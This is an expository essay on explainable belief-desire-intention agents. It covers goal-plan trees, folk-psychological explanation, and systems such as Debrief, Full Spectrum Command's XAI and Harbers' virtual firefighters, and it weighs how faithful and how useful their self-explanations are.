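# Explaining BDI agents to users through goals, beliefs and plans

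## BDI agents and what it means to explain their actions

A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent is a computer program that chooses its actions by reasoning over its stored beliefs about the world, its goals (also called desires), and its intentions, which are the plans it has committed to and is carrying out. The design came out of a collaboration between philosophers and computer scientists in the 1980s. Engineers have used it to manage air traffic and telecommunications networks, diagnose faults on the space shuttle, simulate air combat and, more recently, control household robots. Belief, desire and intention are technical terms here. A belief is an entry in a data structure, which may be false, and calling it a belief does not mean the agent is conscious.

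In everyday talk, people explain each other's actions through beliefs and goals. If someone wonders why a neighbour took an umbrella, "she thought it would rain" is usually enough. Researchers have therefore proposed that a BDI agent can explain its actions to users with no technical training by reporting the beliefs and goals behind them in everyday terms. Even if users understood such a report, liked it or worked better after hearing it, that would not show that the report accurately describes the program.

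### How a BDI agent chooses an action

The idea of treating intentions as distinct from desires and beliefs comes from the philosopher Michael Bratman. In *Two Faces of Intention*, he argued that people are planners who often decide in advance what they will do, and so disagreed with several contemporaries who reduced intentions to certain desires and beliefs. Bratman (1987) develops this idea in a book that treats intentions as elements of partial plans. For example, someone who has decided to read a certain book today still has to work out whether to borrow or buy it, but she can stop considering everything else she might do with the day.

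That saving of thought matters to machines too, since the world can change while a program is still calculating. Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, sketched an architecture in which the agent's existing plans filter out incompatible options before deliberation starts, while an override mechanism lets through the few that might justify reopening a decision. Philosophers still dispute whether intentions are just beliefs and desires. Cariani, in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, argues that a designer can ignore this dispute, because if intentions do a distinct job in the program, that is reason enough to single them out.

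Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff, of the Australian Artificial Intelligence Institute, turned the theory into a software model. *BDI Agents* (Rao and Georgeff, 1995) derives the three components from the demands of tasks such as air-traffic management. The program needs beliefs because no single sensor reading shows the whole situation. It needs desires because it has several objectives, some of which may conflict. Recomputing the best choice after every change takes too long, and finishing every course of action regardless of events risks failure, so the program also needs stored intentions that it reconsiders only sometimes.

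The agent draws its intentions from a library of ready-made plans. In *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025) write a plan as π = (τ, γ, β). The trigger τ is the event that calls for the plan. The context condition γ states what the agent must believe for the plan to be usable. The body β is a sequence of steps, each of which is an action or a smaller task with its own plans. The agent can adopt π when an event matches τ and the agent's current beliefs B entail γ (B ⊨ γ).

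1. The agent perceives: it takes in sensor readings, messages and requests as events.
2. It updates its beliefs to fit them.
3. For each new goal or other event, it finds the plans in its library whose triggers match.
4. It discards the plans whose context conditions do not hold according to its beliefs.
5. It commits to one of the plans that remain, which thereby becomes an intention.
6. It acts, by carrying out the next step of an intention. If that step is a subgoal, the subgoal becomes a new event and the search for plans starts again one level down.

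The agent also drops goals it has achieved and intentions it can no longer fulfil, and then the cycle repeats. Rao and Georgeff's own loop has the same operations in a slightly different order, with the agent taking in new events after it acts.

Because of step 5, an agent's current beliefs may not explain its current actions. Rao and Georgeff describe OASIS, an air-traffic system then on trial at Sydney airport, in which one agent worked out the landing order. Having chosen an order, the agent kept to it until it believed that all the aircraft had landed, or no longer believed that the next one could meet its assigned time. A change in the wind did not by itself make it reconsider. If a controller had asked half an hour later why a certain flight was third, the explanation would have been what the agent believed when it committed to the order, not what it believed about the wind at that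 moment. To explain its actions, an agent therefore needs a trace, a time-ordered record of its beliefs, goals, plan choices and actions.

### The goal-plan tree

Because plans contain subgoals and subgoals call up further plans, a designer can draw everything an agent might do for one goal as a tree. Here is a small one, for a household robot with a basket of wet laundry:

- Goal: dry the laundry (do one of the two below)
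  - Action: run the dryer (condition: the dryer is free)
  - Plan: hang the laundry outside (condition: it is not raining; do both steps in order)
    - Action: carry the basket to the garden
    - Action: peg the clothes on the line

*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) formally defines a tree of goals and actions that covers a wide range of BDI software. Every node is either an action, with a pre-condition and a post-condition, or a goal with at least one child, so the leaves are always actions. The plan to hang out the laundry, for example, counts as a goal whose children are its steps. A goal of type *all* requires all its children in any order, and *seq* requires them in sequence. A goal of type *one* requires a single child, which the agent selects from those whose conditions hold. In the variant *sone*, the agent considers the children in a fixed order and may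 take a later one only if the conditions of all the earlier ones are false. In the variant *xone*, no two children can ever be available together.

If the robot believes that the dryer is in use and that it is not raining, it may carry the basket to the garden. An explanation starts at that action and moves up the goal tree. The explanatory factors are the robot's goal of hanging the laundry outside in order to dry it, its belief that it was not raining, and its belief that the dryer was in use. If the dryer had been free, the robot's beliefs alone would not explain the choice, and the explanation would also need the robot's preference for the line over the dryer. The explanation also depends on the type of the top goal. If the designer had made it *sone*, with the dryer listed first, the robot would go to the garden only when the dryer was unavailable, so the explanation would not include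 a preference. Designers of training simulations have used such trees to let virtual characters explain themselves to trainees.

### How people explain what someone did

In philosophy, folk psychology is the everyday practice of explaining people's behaviour by what they believe, want and intend. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as a Theory* describes it as the capacities to predict human behaviour, to attribute mental states, and to explain behaviour by those states. The psychologist Bertram Malle has studied these explanations in detail, and most work on self-explaining BDI agents relies on his account.

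Malle starts from the idea that people treat intentional and unintentional behaviour differently. Malle, Knobe and Nelson, in *Actor–Observer Asymmetries in Explanations of Behavior*, compare "Anne studied all night because she wanted to do well" with "Anne was nervous because she wanted to do well". The clause after "because" is the same, but in the first sentence it gives a reason on which Anne based her decision, and in the second it gives the cause of a state she did not choose. Explaining an action by a reason assumes subjectivity, meaning that the person was aware of the reason and acted on it, whether or not it matched the facts. It also assumes rationality, meaning that the action made sense given what the person believed and wanted. For example, someone might go running because they want to get in better shape and believe that running will achieve this.

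Reasons are mostly beliefs or desires, and the choice between them changes what the listener learns. Citing a desire draws attention to what the person lacks, while citing a belief is more likely to bring in details of the decision, including the options the person rejected. Speakers can also mark a belief as the person's own ("because she thinks they have the best cappuccino") or state it directly ("because they have the best cappuccino"). Knobe and Malle, in *Self and Other in the Explanation of Behavior*, list valuings as another type of reason, which express liking or disliking for an action or its outcome. Winikoff, Sidorenko and colleagues, in *Why Bad Coffee?*, later built valuings into an explanation algorithm in the narrower form of a preference for one option over another.

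Some explanations of an intentional act cite the background to a person's reasons instead of the reasons themselves. In "Kim didn't vote because she is lazy", laziness is part of that background, since Kim did not think "I am lazy, therefore I shouldn't vote". Malle and colleagues call this a causal history of reasons. A BDI agent has a causal history too, in the decisions of whoever wrote its plans. Its beliefs and goals don't record those decisions, so explanations generated from the tree leave them out.

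For the philosopher Daniel Dennett, a system has beliefs if treating it as a rational agent reliably predicts what it does, whether or not it stores its reasons. In this approach, which he calls the intentional stance, an observer works out which beliefs and desires the system ought to have, given its situation and purpose, and predicts that it will act on them. His best-known example is a chess computer. An opponent can predict its moves by assuming that it wants to win and has noticed the threat to its queen, without knowing anything about its code. The stance works equally well on a BDI agent and on a chess program that contains no entry for a desire to win.

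Systems that generate explanations make a stronger assumption, that the agent stores beliefs and goals and uses them to select its actions. They need this assumption because two agents can behave identically for different reasons. One laundry robot might hang out the washing because the dryer is in use, and another because it prefers the line. An observer taking the intentional stance could ascribe either reason to either robot, so only their stored beliefs and goals distinguish the two.

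### Why a BDI agent should be intelligible, and why it might mislead

Winikoff and colleagues argue that users should be able to follow a BDI agent's explanation if it reports the beliefs, goals and any preferences behind an action. Explanations in familiar concepts are easier to understand, and people explain their own actions by beliefs, desires and valuings. Experiments indicate that they explain the behaviour of robots in the same way. A BDI agent selects its actions by beliefs and goals, to which a designer can add preferences.

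The premise that the program contains beliefs, desires and intentions is safe because designers put them there. Rao and Georgeff granted that a system specified in these terms need not contain a separate data structure for each. They included the structures anyway, partly because these are useful when the system must communicate with humans, and Rao (1996) observed that implemented BDI systems had tended to do the same. The last premise, that familiar concepts aid understanding, is much weaker. It is plausible, but only experiments with users can settle it. The argument also doesn't establish which beliefs and goals to report. Any sizeable agent has many behind each action, and Sado, Loo and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots*, point out that not all of them help.

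A different objection concerns the human model itself. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson presented evidence that people are often wrong about why they did something. In one study they asked passers-by to pick the best of four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, yet people chose the rightmost almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when asked directly, nearly everyone denied that it had influenced them. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often answer such questions from shared ideas about what plausibly causes what, without access to the process that produced the choice. This does not contradict Malle's theory, which describes the explanations people give, not their accuracy; Knobe and Malle write that people know "or believe they know" their own reasons.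 An explanation can therefore have exactly the form of a human one and still be made up after the fact.

The usual reply is that a program need not rely on introspection. Its reasons can be looked up. As Sado and colleagues describe the method, a log preserves the agent's earlier mental states and actions, and on request an algorithm selects beliefs and goals from it. I think this reply is right as far as it goes,

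 but it covers only systems that take their explanations from such a log. Sado and colleagues also describe post-hoc techniques, which can produce an explanation without following the reasoning that led to the decision, and these are open to the same doubt as the stocking-buyers.

An explanation looked up in a BDI agent's goal tree contains only what the designer wrote there. Harbers, van den Bosch and Meyer, in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Agent Behavior*, give an example from a training program in which a virtual job applicant negotiates terms of employment. In their first goal tree, the applicant proposed a 40-hour week because it wanted to explore each side's wishes on working hours. That explanation was useless to a trainee, so they drew a second tree, in which the applicant made the same proposal because it wanted time to prepare for a long trip. Each explanation named a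 goal that its program contained, but the applicant behaved identically in both versions. A log can show that a goal with a given name was on the path to an action, but whether the name fairly describes what the program does there depends on the person who chose it.

### Four measures of an explanation

Studies of BDI agents often report that an explanation was "good", and the word covers at least four properties.

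A user has understood an explanation if they can then say correctly what the agent was trying to do and why. *The Mirror Agent Model* (2026) makes this precise by calling an agent explicable if a human correctly understands its intention. The agent tries to keep the distance |P_R − P_R^H| small, where P_R is the model that produces its intention and P_R^H is its estimate of the observer's model of it. Researchers can test understanding by asking users to name the agent's goal or predict its next action. Asking users whether they feel they understand measures their perceived understanding instead.

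An explanation is preferred if users rate or rank it above the alternatives. This is the easiest property to measure, since a questionnaire with a few written scenarios is enough.

An explanation is effective if it helps users do something, such as learn a task, coordinate with a robot, or trust a system only as much as it deserves. Whether users like an explanation is a poor measure of its effectiveness. Sado and colleagues cite an experiment by Hase and Bansal in which people's ratings of explanations did not predict how much the explanations helped them anticipate what a system would do. For the same reason, Winikoff tests separately whether users prefer his explanations and whether the explanations work.

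An explanation is faithful if it names factors that determined the action and omits none in a way that misleads. Because faithfulness is a relation between the explanation and the program, the evidence for it has to come from the program's trace, or from changing a factor and running the agent again to see whether it acts differently, rather than from user surveys. An explanation can be faithful even when the agent's beliefs are false. If a laundry robot's rain sensor is broken and it hangs the clothes outside in the rain, "I believed that it was not raining" is a faithful explanation, although "it was not raining" would be false. Omissions are harder to judge because they depend on what the user wanted to know. "I believed that it was not raining" is enough for someone who asks why the robot risked hanging clothes outside in April. But it would mislead someone who had expected the robot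 to use the dryer, because it suggests that the robot chose the clothesline for the good weather, when the dryer was already in use.

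## Combat simulations: plans that pilots could read and the first characters that explained themselves

Military simulation was an early practical use of BDI agents, and people who had not programmed the agents needed to understand them. Fighter pilots supplied the tactics and needed to check that the programmers had understood those tactics. Developers said that the pilots could work with the agents' plans directly. Trainees fought beside or against simulated soldiers and wanted to know afterwards why the soldiers had acted as they did, so researchers built the first simulated characters that could explain their own actions.

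### Tactics that pilots could read

The agent programme at Australia's Defence Science and Technology Organisation (DSTO) began in 1990, according to *Simulating Fighter Pilots* (Heinze, Papasimeon and colleagues, 2008). Its analysts had been writing air combat tactics in Fortran, a procedural language, and their frustration with this led them to dMARS, a BDI system from the institute where Rao and Georgeff worked. The result was SWARMM, a simulator of whole air missions. According to *The Potential for Intelligent Software Agents in Defence Simulation* (Lucas and Goss, 1999), SWARMM was the first application to put BDI agents into teams, and its success encouraged DSTO to build others.

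Heinze, Smith and Cross (1998), in *Thinking quickly*, count finding out what pilots know among the largest hurdles in building such simulations, because the people with that knowledge had little time and little experience of designing software. Once the tactics were in agents, they write, serving air force staff became involved in modifying, designing and developing the simulations themselves.

The form of a BDI plan could help pilots check an agent's behavior. A plan for firing a missile might have as its trigger that the agent has settled on a flight path to the target, and as its context condition that the target is hostile. A pilot who has never programmed could read those two lines and object that the rules of engagement must also permit the shot. The programmer could then add that condition, and the pilot could check the correction. In procedural code, the same condition may be one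 test among many in a long calculation, and so harder for the pilot to find.

The evidence that this happened is the developers' own account of their work. *Thinking quickly* reports that involving air force staff dramatically cut the time needed to prototype, test and commission software, and led to simulations that the Royal Australian Air Force trusted, but its abstract gives no figures for either. Lucas and Goss attribute part of the agents' success to how easily users could set up and change tactics from one study to the next. They report no measurement of this, and Lucas's company sold JACK, a BDI platform that their paper presents as the next step. Researchers could have run a direct test without much difficulty by planting the same errors in a set of plans and in equivalent procedural code, then counting how many the pilots found in each.

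The testimony is most convincing in its narrowest claim, that air force staff changed the models, which they could hardly have done without understanding them. The air force's confidence is harder to interpret, since people may also trust a simulation simply because they helped make it. Approving the plans one by one does not validate the agent, because its behaviour depends on which plans it adopts, in what order, and on what it believes at the time.

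Emma Norling carried the approach from the air force to computer games. She interviewed expert players of the shooting game Quake 2 and used their answers to write the plans of a BDI player. She argues that the method works because experts already describe their play in terms of what they believed, wanted and intended, so the programmer has less to translate. Other researchers have cited her work as evidence that BDI agents make believable game characters. That is a different claim, since a player can find an opponent lifelike without seeing its plans.

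In interviews, both pilots and players describe how they think they decide, which can be far from how they actually decide, as the stocking-buyers in Nisbett and Wilson's study show. A pilot who reads a plan and approves it confirms that it matches the tactic as pilots describe it. Checking whether pilots follow the plan in the air would require flight data.

### Debrief: finding reasons by rerunning the decision

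Watching an agent fly is not enough to tell whether it reasons correctly, because its behaviour depends on how it assesses the situation and on goals that change from moment to moment. Johnson (1994), in *Agents that Learn to Explain Themselves*, gives this as a motive for Debrief, a program that lets a simulated fighter pilot explain its decisions after a mission. Human pilots already do this in debriefings, where they describe the engagement from their own perspective and justify their main decisions, including their judgement of whether an aircraft was a threat.

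Debrief explained the actions of TacAir-Soar, an automated pilot that had flown in constrained simulations against expert human pilots (Tambe, Johnson and colleagues, 1995, *Intelligent Agents for Interactive Simulation Environments*). TacAir-Soar runs on Soar, an architecture based on a theory of human cognition. Soar is not a BDI system, but its parts are similar. The agent keeps a *state*, a set of attributes with values, which serves as its beliefs. It chooses among *operators*, steps such as firing a weapon, within a *problem space*, which groups the operators for one kind of task, such as intercepting an aircraft. If-then rules carry out all of this.

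Whenever such an agent applies an operator that the designer has marked as worth explaining, Debrief stores what has changed in the state, and it later works out the agent's reasons by experiment. Johnson chose this smaller record over the obvious method of printing the rules the agent used, because more than 6,000 rules fire in a typical mission and earlier experience had shown that rule traces make poor explanations. They are full of programming detail, and they leave out both knowledge of the subject and the designer's rationale.

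In Johnson's example, a fighter on patrol detects a bogey, an unidentified aircraft, on its radar. An E-2C surveillance aircraft confirms that the bogey is hostile. The fighter closes in, destroys it with a missile and resumes its patrol. Afterwards the user asks for a summary of the mission, selects the line "I started using my weapons", and asks why.

1. Debrief recalls the decision. The operator was Employ-Weapons, the problem space was Intercept, and the agent had just chosen its path to the bogey, known as the intercept geometry.
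2. It rebuilds the agent's state at that moment and reruns the decision unchanged, with the agent disconnected from the simulator. If the agent chooses Employ-Weapons again, the reconstruction is good enough to experiment on. Debrief needs this check because it saves the state only after the agent has selected an operator, and the operator may already have altered something.
3. It removes one attribute from the state and reruns the decision. If the agent now chooses a different operator, the attribute mattered.
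4. If the attribute is an object with attributes of its own, as the bogey is, Debrief tests those in the same way. Here it needed seven reruns: two to establish that the bogey mattered, and five to find which facts about it did.
5. It puts the attributes that mattered into an English sentence, and adds what the agent might have done had the situation been slightly different.

Debrief treats an attribute a of state s as a factor in the agent's choice of operator, D(s), when removing a changes that choice, so that D(s \ {a}) ≠ D(s). For the missile, the factors were that the fighter had contact with the bogey, the bogey was hostile and the primary threat, the rules of engagement were satisfied, and an intercept geometry had been selected. Debrief listed flying towards the bogey and reducing the distance as the alternative.

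The user can then question any of these factors. When asked why the agent believed the rules of engagement were satisfied, Debrief answered that the bogey was hostile, the fighter had identified it electronically, and the E-2C had confirmed the identification. To find these reasons, Debrief goes back to the moment the belief first appeared and determines which operator created it and what that operator depended on. Soar also saves the result of each rerun as a new rule, so a question about a similar missile in a later mission may need few or no reruns.

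Some of the states that Debrief tests could never occur in flight. If it removes only the fact that the bogey is hostile, the agent still has permission to fire at an aircraft it has no reason to think is an enemy. The agent often infers the missing fact again, and Debrief has to detect this so that it does not treat the fact as irrelevant. Reasons that consist in the absence of something are a more serious problem. If a pilot fires because no friendly aircraft is in the way, the state may contain no attribute for Debrief to remove, and Johnson concedes that Debrief may then miss the reason. Programmers can avoid this by storing an explicit value such as "unknown", provided they foresee the need.

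Fighter pilots of the US Naval Reserve tried Debrief while it was still in development. Johnson reports that they found the explanations extremely helpful for validating the agent and for building confidence in it, but he doesn't give the number of pilots or any scores. The pilots kept wanting to question statements inside the explanations, so he added the questions about beliefs. They cared much less about the clumsy English, which he considered the weakest part of the system. The evidence that Debrief's explanations are faithful is stronger than the evidence that they help users, because Debrief tests each factor on the program that made the decision.

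### When one action has two possible reasons

The researchers who later built virtual firefighters that explain themselves from stored goals objected that Debrief derives what the agent's reasons must have been, even though the same action can have different reasons. A firefighter may search a basement on his own initiative or because his commander ordered it. The two cases look the same from outside, but a commander who doesn't know that the firefighter acted on his own initiative may give an order that puts him in danger.

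The objection would be decisive if Debrief had only the agent's behaviour to work from, but Debrief starts from the agent's recorded state and reruns the agent's own decision procedure. If the commander's order is the only thing in that state that would send the firefighter downstairs, removing it changes the decision, and Debrief will name the order as the reason.

The method fails in two situations. The first is when the state contains both an order o and the firefighter's own idea i, and either would have been enough to send him to the basement. Removing just one of them doesn't change his decision, so D(s \ {o}) = D(s \ {i}) = D(s), and a procedure that removes one attribute at a time reports neither. Removing attributes in pairs would reveal them, but the number of reruns grows quickly, and a state with 20 attributes already has 190 pairs. The second is when the program sends the firefighter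 to the basement without recording where the idea came from. No experiment on the state can then recover the reason, and looking up stored goals will find it only if the designer has given the two cases different goals.

A lookup, by contrast, may report a goal that has no influence on what the agent does, because a designer can change the goals without changing the behaviour, as the virtual job applicant's two goal trees showed. Debrief's test would expose such a goal if it were an attribute of the state, because removing it would change nothing. Stored goals are therefore most useful for telling apart reasons that lead to the same action, while reruns help most in showing that a stated reason made a difference.

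Debrief's explanations also include little about purpose. It reruns the decision to fire inside the problem space for intercepting aircraft, so the intention to intercept stays fixed and Debrief cannot identify it as a factor. Harbers and colleagues divide "Why did you perform this action?" into narrower questions: what goal the agent was pursuing, why it wanted that goal, why the action would achieve it, why it acted at that time, and why it did not do something else. Debrief's answer about the missile mostly concerns the timing. Its list of alternatives partly answers the last question, but the listener has to infer the pilot's purpose in shooting down the bogey, which a naval aviator can do easily and a trainee often can't.

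### Soldiers who could describe their task but not justify it

Full Spectrum Command is a training game that the University of Southern California and a commercial studio developed for the US Army. The player commands a light infantry company of about 120 simulated soldiers in a town. *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence System for Small-unit Tactical Behavior* (van Lent, Fisher and Mancuso, 2004) describes a component called Explainable AI, or XAI, that lets the player question those soldiers after the mission. Core, Lane and colleagues credit van Lent, Fisher and Mancuso with coining the term in *Building Explainable Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2006).

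Army training exercises end with an after-action review, where participants discuss what happened, why it happened and how they could have done better. In the game's version, the player replays the mission, stops at any moment, clicks on a soldier and picks a question from a menu. The menu has five questions about the soldier's platoon: what its mission is, how far the mission has got, how the platoon is divided up for it, how many soldiers it has, and how much ammunition is left. Three of the five concern the task, so later accounts of the system are slightly unfair in describing the answers as limited to physical facts such as health and location.

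The program finds the answers in a log. When the player orders a platoon to clear a building, the game assigns one squad to secure the perimeter and the rest to assault the building. It then divides the assault into floors, and the floors into rooms. The log records every task, the unit that received it, and the larger task it belongs to. To answer a question, the XAI component looks up the relevant entries instead of running experiments as Debrief does. It then fills in a sentence template, and the player reads, for instance, that the second platoon's mission is to clear a building in two steps.

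This structure closely resembles a goal-plan tree. Clearing a building corresponds to a *seq* node, with the perimeter first and the assault second. But the structure doesn't include the reason for that order. van Lent and colleagues note that the system cannot tell a trainee why he has to secure the perimeter before the assault, because the simulated soldiers perform the steps by rote. A trainee who wants to learn tactics needs that explanation more than the ammunition count.

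Builders of expert systems, programs that apply a specialist's rules to a problem, had met the same difficulty in the 1970s and 1980s. The best-known case is MYCIN, which diagnosed infections and suggested treatments. One of its rules advised against giving the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight, but did not mention that the drug stains developing teeth. MYCIN could apply the rule correctly and cite it on request, but it could not tell a student why age mattered. The gap became obvious when William Clancey built a tutoring program, GUIDON, on top of MYCIN, because the rules were enough for diagnosis but nobody had written down the other knowledge that students needed. *Design Recommendations to Support Automated Explanation and Tutoring*, by Gomboc, Solomon and colleagues, recounts that GUIDON could take a student through the rules behind a single diagnosis, but could not help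 students organise what seemed to them a large and jumbled body of knowledge.

One remedy was to record the justifications first and derive the program from them. William Swartout and Johanna Moore proposed storing facts about the domain together with problem-solving strategies, and having an automatic program writer produce the expert system from both. van Lent and colleagues favoured a similar approach for their simulated soldiers. Programmers would encode the principles of infantry tactics, and a planner would work out the behaviour from them, so the behaviour and its explanation would have to match because they came from the same source. They thought attaching a note of the motive to each task by hand would be too laborious, since someone would have to revise the notes whenever a task changed.

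In the same project, early versions also answered questions about squads and the still smaller fire teams. The developers removed these answers, partly to keep company commanders focused on their platoons and partly because the answers exposed behaviour that did not follow US Army doctrine. Anyone watching the game would have missed these departures, so the explanations were removed partly because they were faithful to what the agents were doing.

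Nobody measured whether the answers taught the players anything. When the Army Research Institute evaluated the game in 2003, 60 per cent of the soldiers thought it had high training value and 18 per cent saw little or none. The results included nothing about the XAI component, which van Lent and colleagues planned to evaluate separately.

### Looking for motives that the simulators had not stored

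The same institute's next system was meant to work with any simulator and to explain motives as well as tasks. Gomboc and colleagues connected it to Full Spectrum Command and to an Army simulator called the OneSAF Objective System. Each had to provide definitions of the soldiers' behaviours, a description of the scenario, and a record of what changed during the run.

Their example is a fire team clearing a room. The team takes up position outside, one soldier throws in a grenade to suppress enemy fire, and the others enter. In OneSAF, however, throwing the grenade was only the step before entering. The program stored no goal for it, so the system could not answer "Why did you throw a grenade into the room?" It also could not say what else would have suppressed the enemy's fire, because the behaviour listed no alternatives. Nor could it explain why the team had not used another weapon, since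 the preconditions for each action were implicit in the order of the code. The choice of which soldiers should enter first was even less accessible, because it was made in Java code that the explanation system could not interpret.

Gomboc and colleagues list 18 questions that their system could answer for one simulator or both. A soldier could give his health, his location, his unit's task and who he was shooting at, but none of the 18 was a "why" question.

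Even an accurate log could mislead. In one extract from Full Spectrum Command, the program creates a task and updates it four times within two thousandths of a second. It was only filling in the task's details, but an explanation that followed the log literally would describe a soldier who kept changing his mind about what he had been told to do. The researchers recommended that designers mark which entries belong to a single action and store goals, preconditions and effects in a form that other software can read.

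Gomboc and colleagues examined two simulations, though later writers have summarised their work as showing that most simulations do not represent goals, preconditions and effects. Gomboc and colleagues also remark that many other military simulators, like OneSAF, leave the user's high-level goals out of the behaviour model. This is plausible, since a simulator can produce a convincing fire team without them, but the remark is based on their knowledge of the field, not a survey.

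In some cases, the explanations could also include motives. Core and colleagues connected the same architecture to a negotiation trainer, where the student plays an army captain who must persuade a doctor to move his clinic out of a dangerous area. They distinguish three ways of getting behaviours into an explanation system. If the simulator already stores goals, preconditions and effects, the system can import them automatically, and the explanations stay correct when the behaviour changes. If the behaviour consists of rules, a person has to mark which parts of each rule are real preconditions and which are bookkeeping. If it is ordinary procedural code, someone has to write a second description of it by hand, with an expert supplying the missing goals, and repeat the work after every change.

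The doctor's physical actions, such as treating patients, already had preconditions and effects, so the system could import most of them, which exposed some bugs in the model. The doctor's attitude to the captain came from several hundred Soar rules. The researchers concentrated on the rules about trust, which rises and falls with how familiar the captain is, how credible he seems, and how much the doctor feels they share goals. They linked these rules by hand to English paraphrases.

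In a sample session from Core and colleagues, the student, playing a captain, lets slip that his troops are going to attack, and the doctor ends the conversation. Afterwards the student asks the doctor why the negotiation failed, and the doctor says he no longer trusted the captain. Asked further, he explains that his sense of shared goals fell because the captain was committing himself to something the doctor did not want. These answers explain the doctor's behavior and help the student identify the remark he should not have made. Core and colleagues had not yet tested whether students learned from such explanations, but planned to do so with the Army Research Institute.

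The answers about trust come from paraphrases that a person attached to the rules, so their accuracy depends on that person keeping the paraphrases up to date. Core and colleagues acknowledge that, for annotated rules in general, nothing guarantees that a developer who changes a behaviour will update its annotation. If one of the doctor's trust rules changed and its paraphrase did not, the student would still read the old reason.

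## Virtual firefighters that explain themselves to trainees

The doctor's account of his lost trust could go out of date because someone had written it separately from the rules it described. Maaike Harbers, Karel van den Bosch and John-Jules Meyer, of Utrecht University and the Dutch research institute TNO, tried to avoid this problem with virtual firefighters whose behaviour and explanations come from the same goal tree. A firefighter works down the tree to decide what to do, and works back up from an action to find his reasons for it.

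The virtual firefighters play the team of a trainee who is learning to command. If one of them does something other than what the trainee ordered, he may have misunderstood the order or refused it because it was dangerous. The two cases look the same on the screen, but the trainee should learn to speak more clearly in the first and to give safer orders in the second. An explanation from the firefighter could show the trainee which it was.

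### One tree, read in both directions

A slightly simplified version of the firefighter's tree looks like this:

- Goal: handle the incident
  - Goal: extinguish the fire (condition: there is a fire; do one of the two below)
    - Plan: use water (condition: water is available; do both steps in order)
      - Action: go to the house
      - Action: put water on the fire
    - Action: use foam (condition: no water is available)
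  - Goal: save the victim (condition: there is a victim; do both steps in order)
    - Action: go to the house
    - Action: carry the victim away

In the researchers' example, the firefighter hears a fire, sees smoke and infers that the house is burning. This belief activates the goal of extinguishing the fire. He believes that water is available, so he goes to the house and starts putting water on the flames. Then he notices a victim, which activates his second goal, rescuing the victim. There are too few firefighters to pursue both goals at once, so he follows a preference the designers built into the model, that saving a victim is more urgent than saving a building. He stops fighting the fire and carries the victim out.

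If there had been no water, the firefighter would have used foam, and the trainee might ask why. The algorithm starts at that action and collects the reason for each decision on the way up the tree. The firefighter wanted to handle the incident and believed there was a fire, so he wanted to extinguish it, and he chose foam because no water was available. This chain would be much longer in a tree of realistic size, so the algorithm then removes whatever the trainee presumably knows. It can drop the goal of handling the incident, which everyone in the exercise knows, and the belief that there is a fire if the flames are in plain view. The firefighter then answers, "I use foam, because there is no water available".

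The short answer is faithful because the belief about water decided between the two ways of putting out the fire, and the parts the algorithm dropped would have been the same if he had used water. Whether the omissions are harmless depends on the trainee, though, and the filter relies on the designers' guess about what a trainee can see and knows. A commander at the back of the building, where no flames are visible, would get an answer based on the assumption that they know about the fire.

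Going to the house is harder to explain because the action occurs twice in the tree, once as a step in fighting the fire and once as a step in the rescue. The algorithm climbs from both places until the paths meet, here at the top goal, and reports the beliefs that determined the choice there. The firefighter explains that he is going to the house because there is a victim and saving a victim has priority over extinguishing a fire. Saying only that he was going there to save the victim would also have removed the ambiguity, but from the longer answer the trainee also learns that he weighed the two tasks and how he ranks them.

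### A true reason that can mislead

The climbing method works as long as the firefighter finishes the plan he started, but the researchers describe a case in which he doesn't. He goes to the house to extinguish the fire, sees a victim when he arrives, and starts the rescue instead. When the trainee later asks why he went to the house, the algorithm answers that he went to extinguish the fire. This is true, but the trainee may conclude that he never noticed the victim. A fuller answer would add that he then changed his goal and that being at the house also helped with the rescue. The algorithm can't give this answer because it follows the line from one action to the top of the tree, and the change of goal isn't on that line.

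The opposite mistake would be to use the firefighter's beliefs at the time of the question, as with the landing order at Sydney airport. The algorithm would then report that he went to the house to save the victim, which is not why he set out.

A trace with times makes it possible to avoid both mistakes, because it shows which goal was active when the firefighter set out, when he first believed there was a victim, and when his goal changed. The algorithm would still need a rule for when to mention the change. A trainee reviewing the rescue needs to hear about it, but one who only wants to know why the firefighter left the truck probably doesn't.

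### Keeping a record without disturbing the agent

The researchers list four requirements for an agent that explains itself this way. It must represent its beliefs and goals explicitly, so that explanations can refer to them. The way it gets from beliefs and goals to actions must be reproducible, including why it did things in a certain order and why one goal outranked another. It must have access to its own states and processes (introspection). It also needs memory, because trainees ask their questions after the exercise.

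A log covers the last two. The explanation algorithm reads it only when a trainee asks, so the agent doesn't need to reflect on itself while choosing what to do, and fairly modest introspection is enough.

The second requirement is harder to meet, because part of the reasoning may not be written down anywhere as a belief or a goal. The researchers worked in 2APL, a programming language for BDI agents, whose rules name a goal, a belief and the plan to adopt when the agent has both. Consider a firefighter who normally rescues victims first, unless there is a danger of explosion:

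1. To handle an incident, if there is a danger of explosion, extinguish the fire.
2. To handle an incident, if there is a victim, save the victim.
3. To handle an incident, if there is a fire, extinguish the fire.

The interpreter, which runs the rules, applies the first one that fits. If the firefighter believes there is both a victim and a danger of explosion, he fights the fire first. If a programmer moves the first rule to the bottom of the list, he goes for the victim instead. This priority exists only in the order of the rules, so a log of goals, beliefs and rules will not contain it. When the second rule applies, the log will show that he believed there was a victim, but not that he would have fought the fire first if he had also believed there was a danger of explosion. Debrief could miss reasons of the same kind.

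A programmer can instead write the same choice as a chain of if-then-else statements. This makes the priority explicit, but the goals and beliefs are no longer separate items that an explanation can cite. In either style, the programmer has to add the missing information by hand. Even then, the log would not include the reason explosion danger comes first, which is that an explosion could create many more victims. As with MYCIN's rule about tetracycline, the program can apply the priority without containing its justification.

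Keeping the log can also interfere with the behaviour it records. If the firefighter records each action as a new belief after completing it, an interruption may come between the action and the record. For example, he puts out the fire, turns at once to the victim, and never records that the fire is out. After the rescue he goes back to fight a fire that no longer exists. If he records the action before doing it, an interruption can leave him believing he has done something he hasn't. The researchers addressed this in 2APL by joining the action and its record into an atomic plan, which the agent's other plans cannot interrupt. The drawback is that he can't break off such a step halfway if something more urgent comes up.

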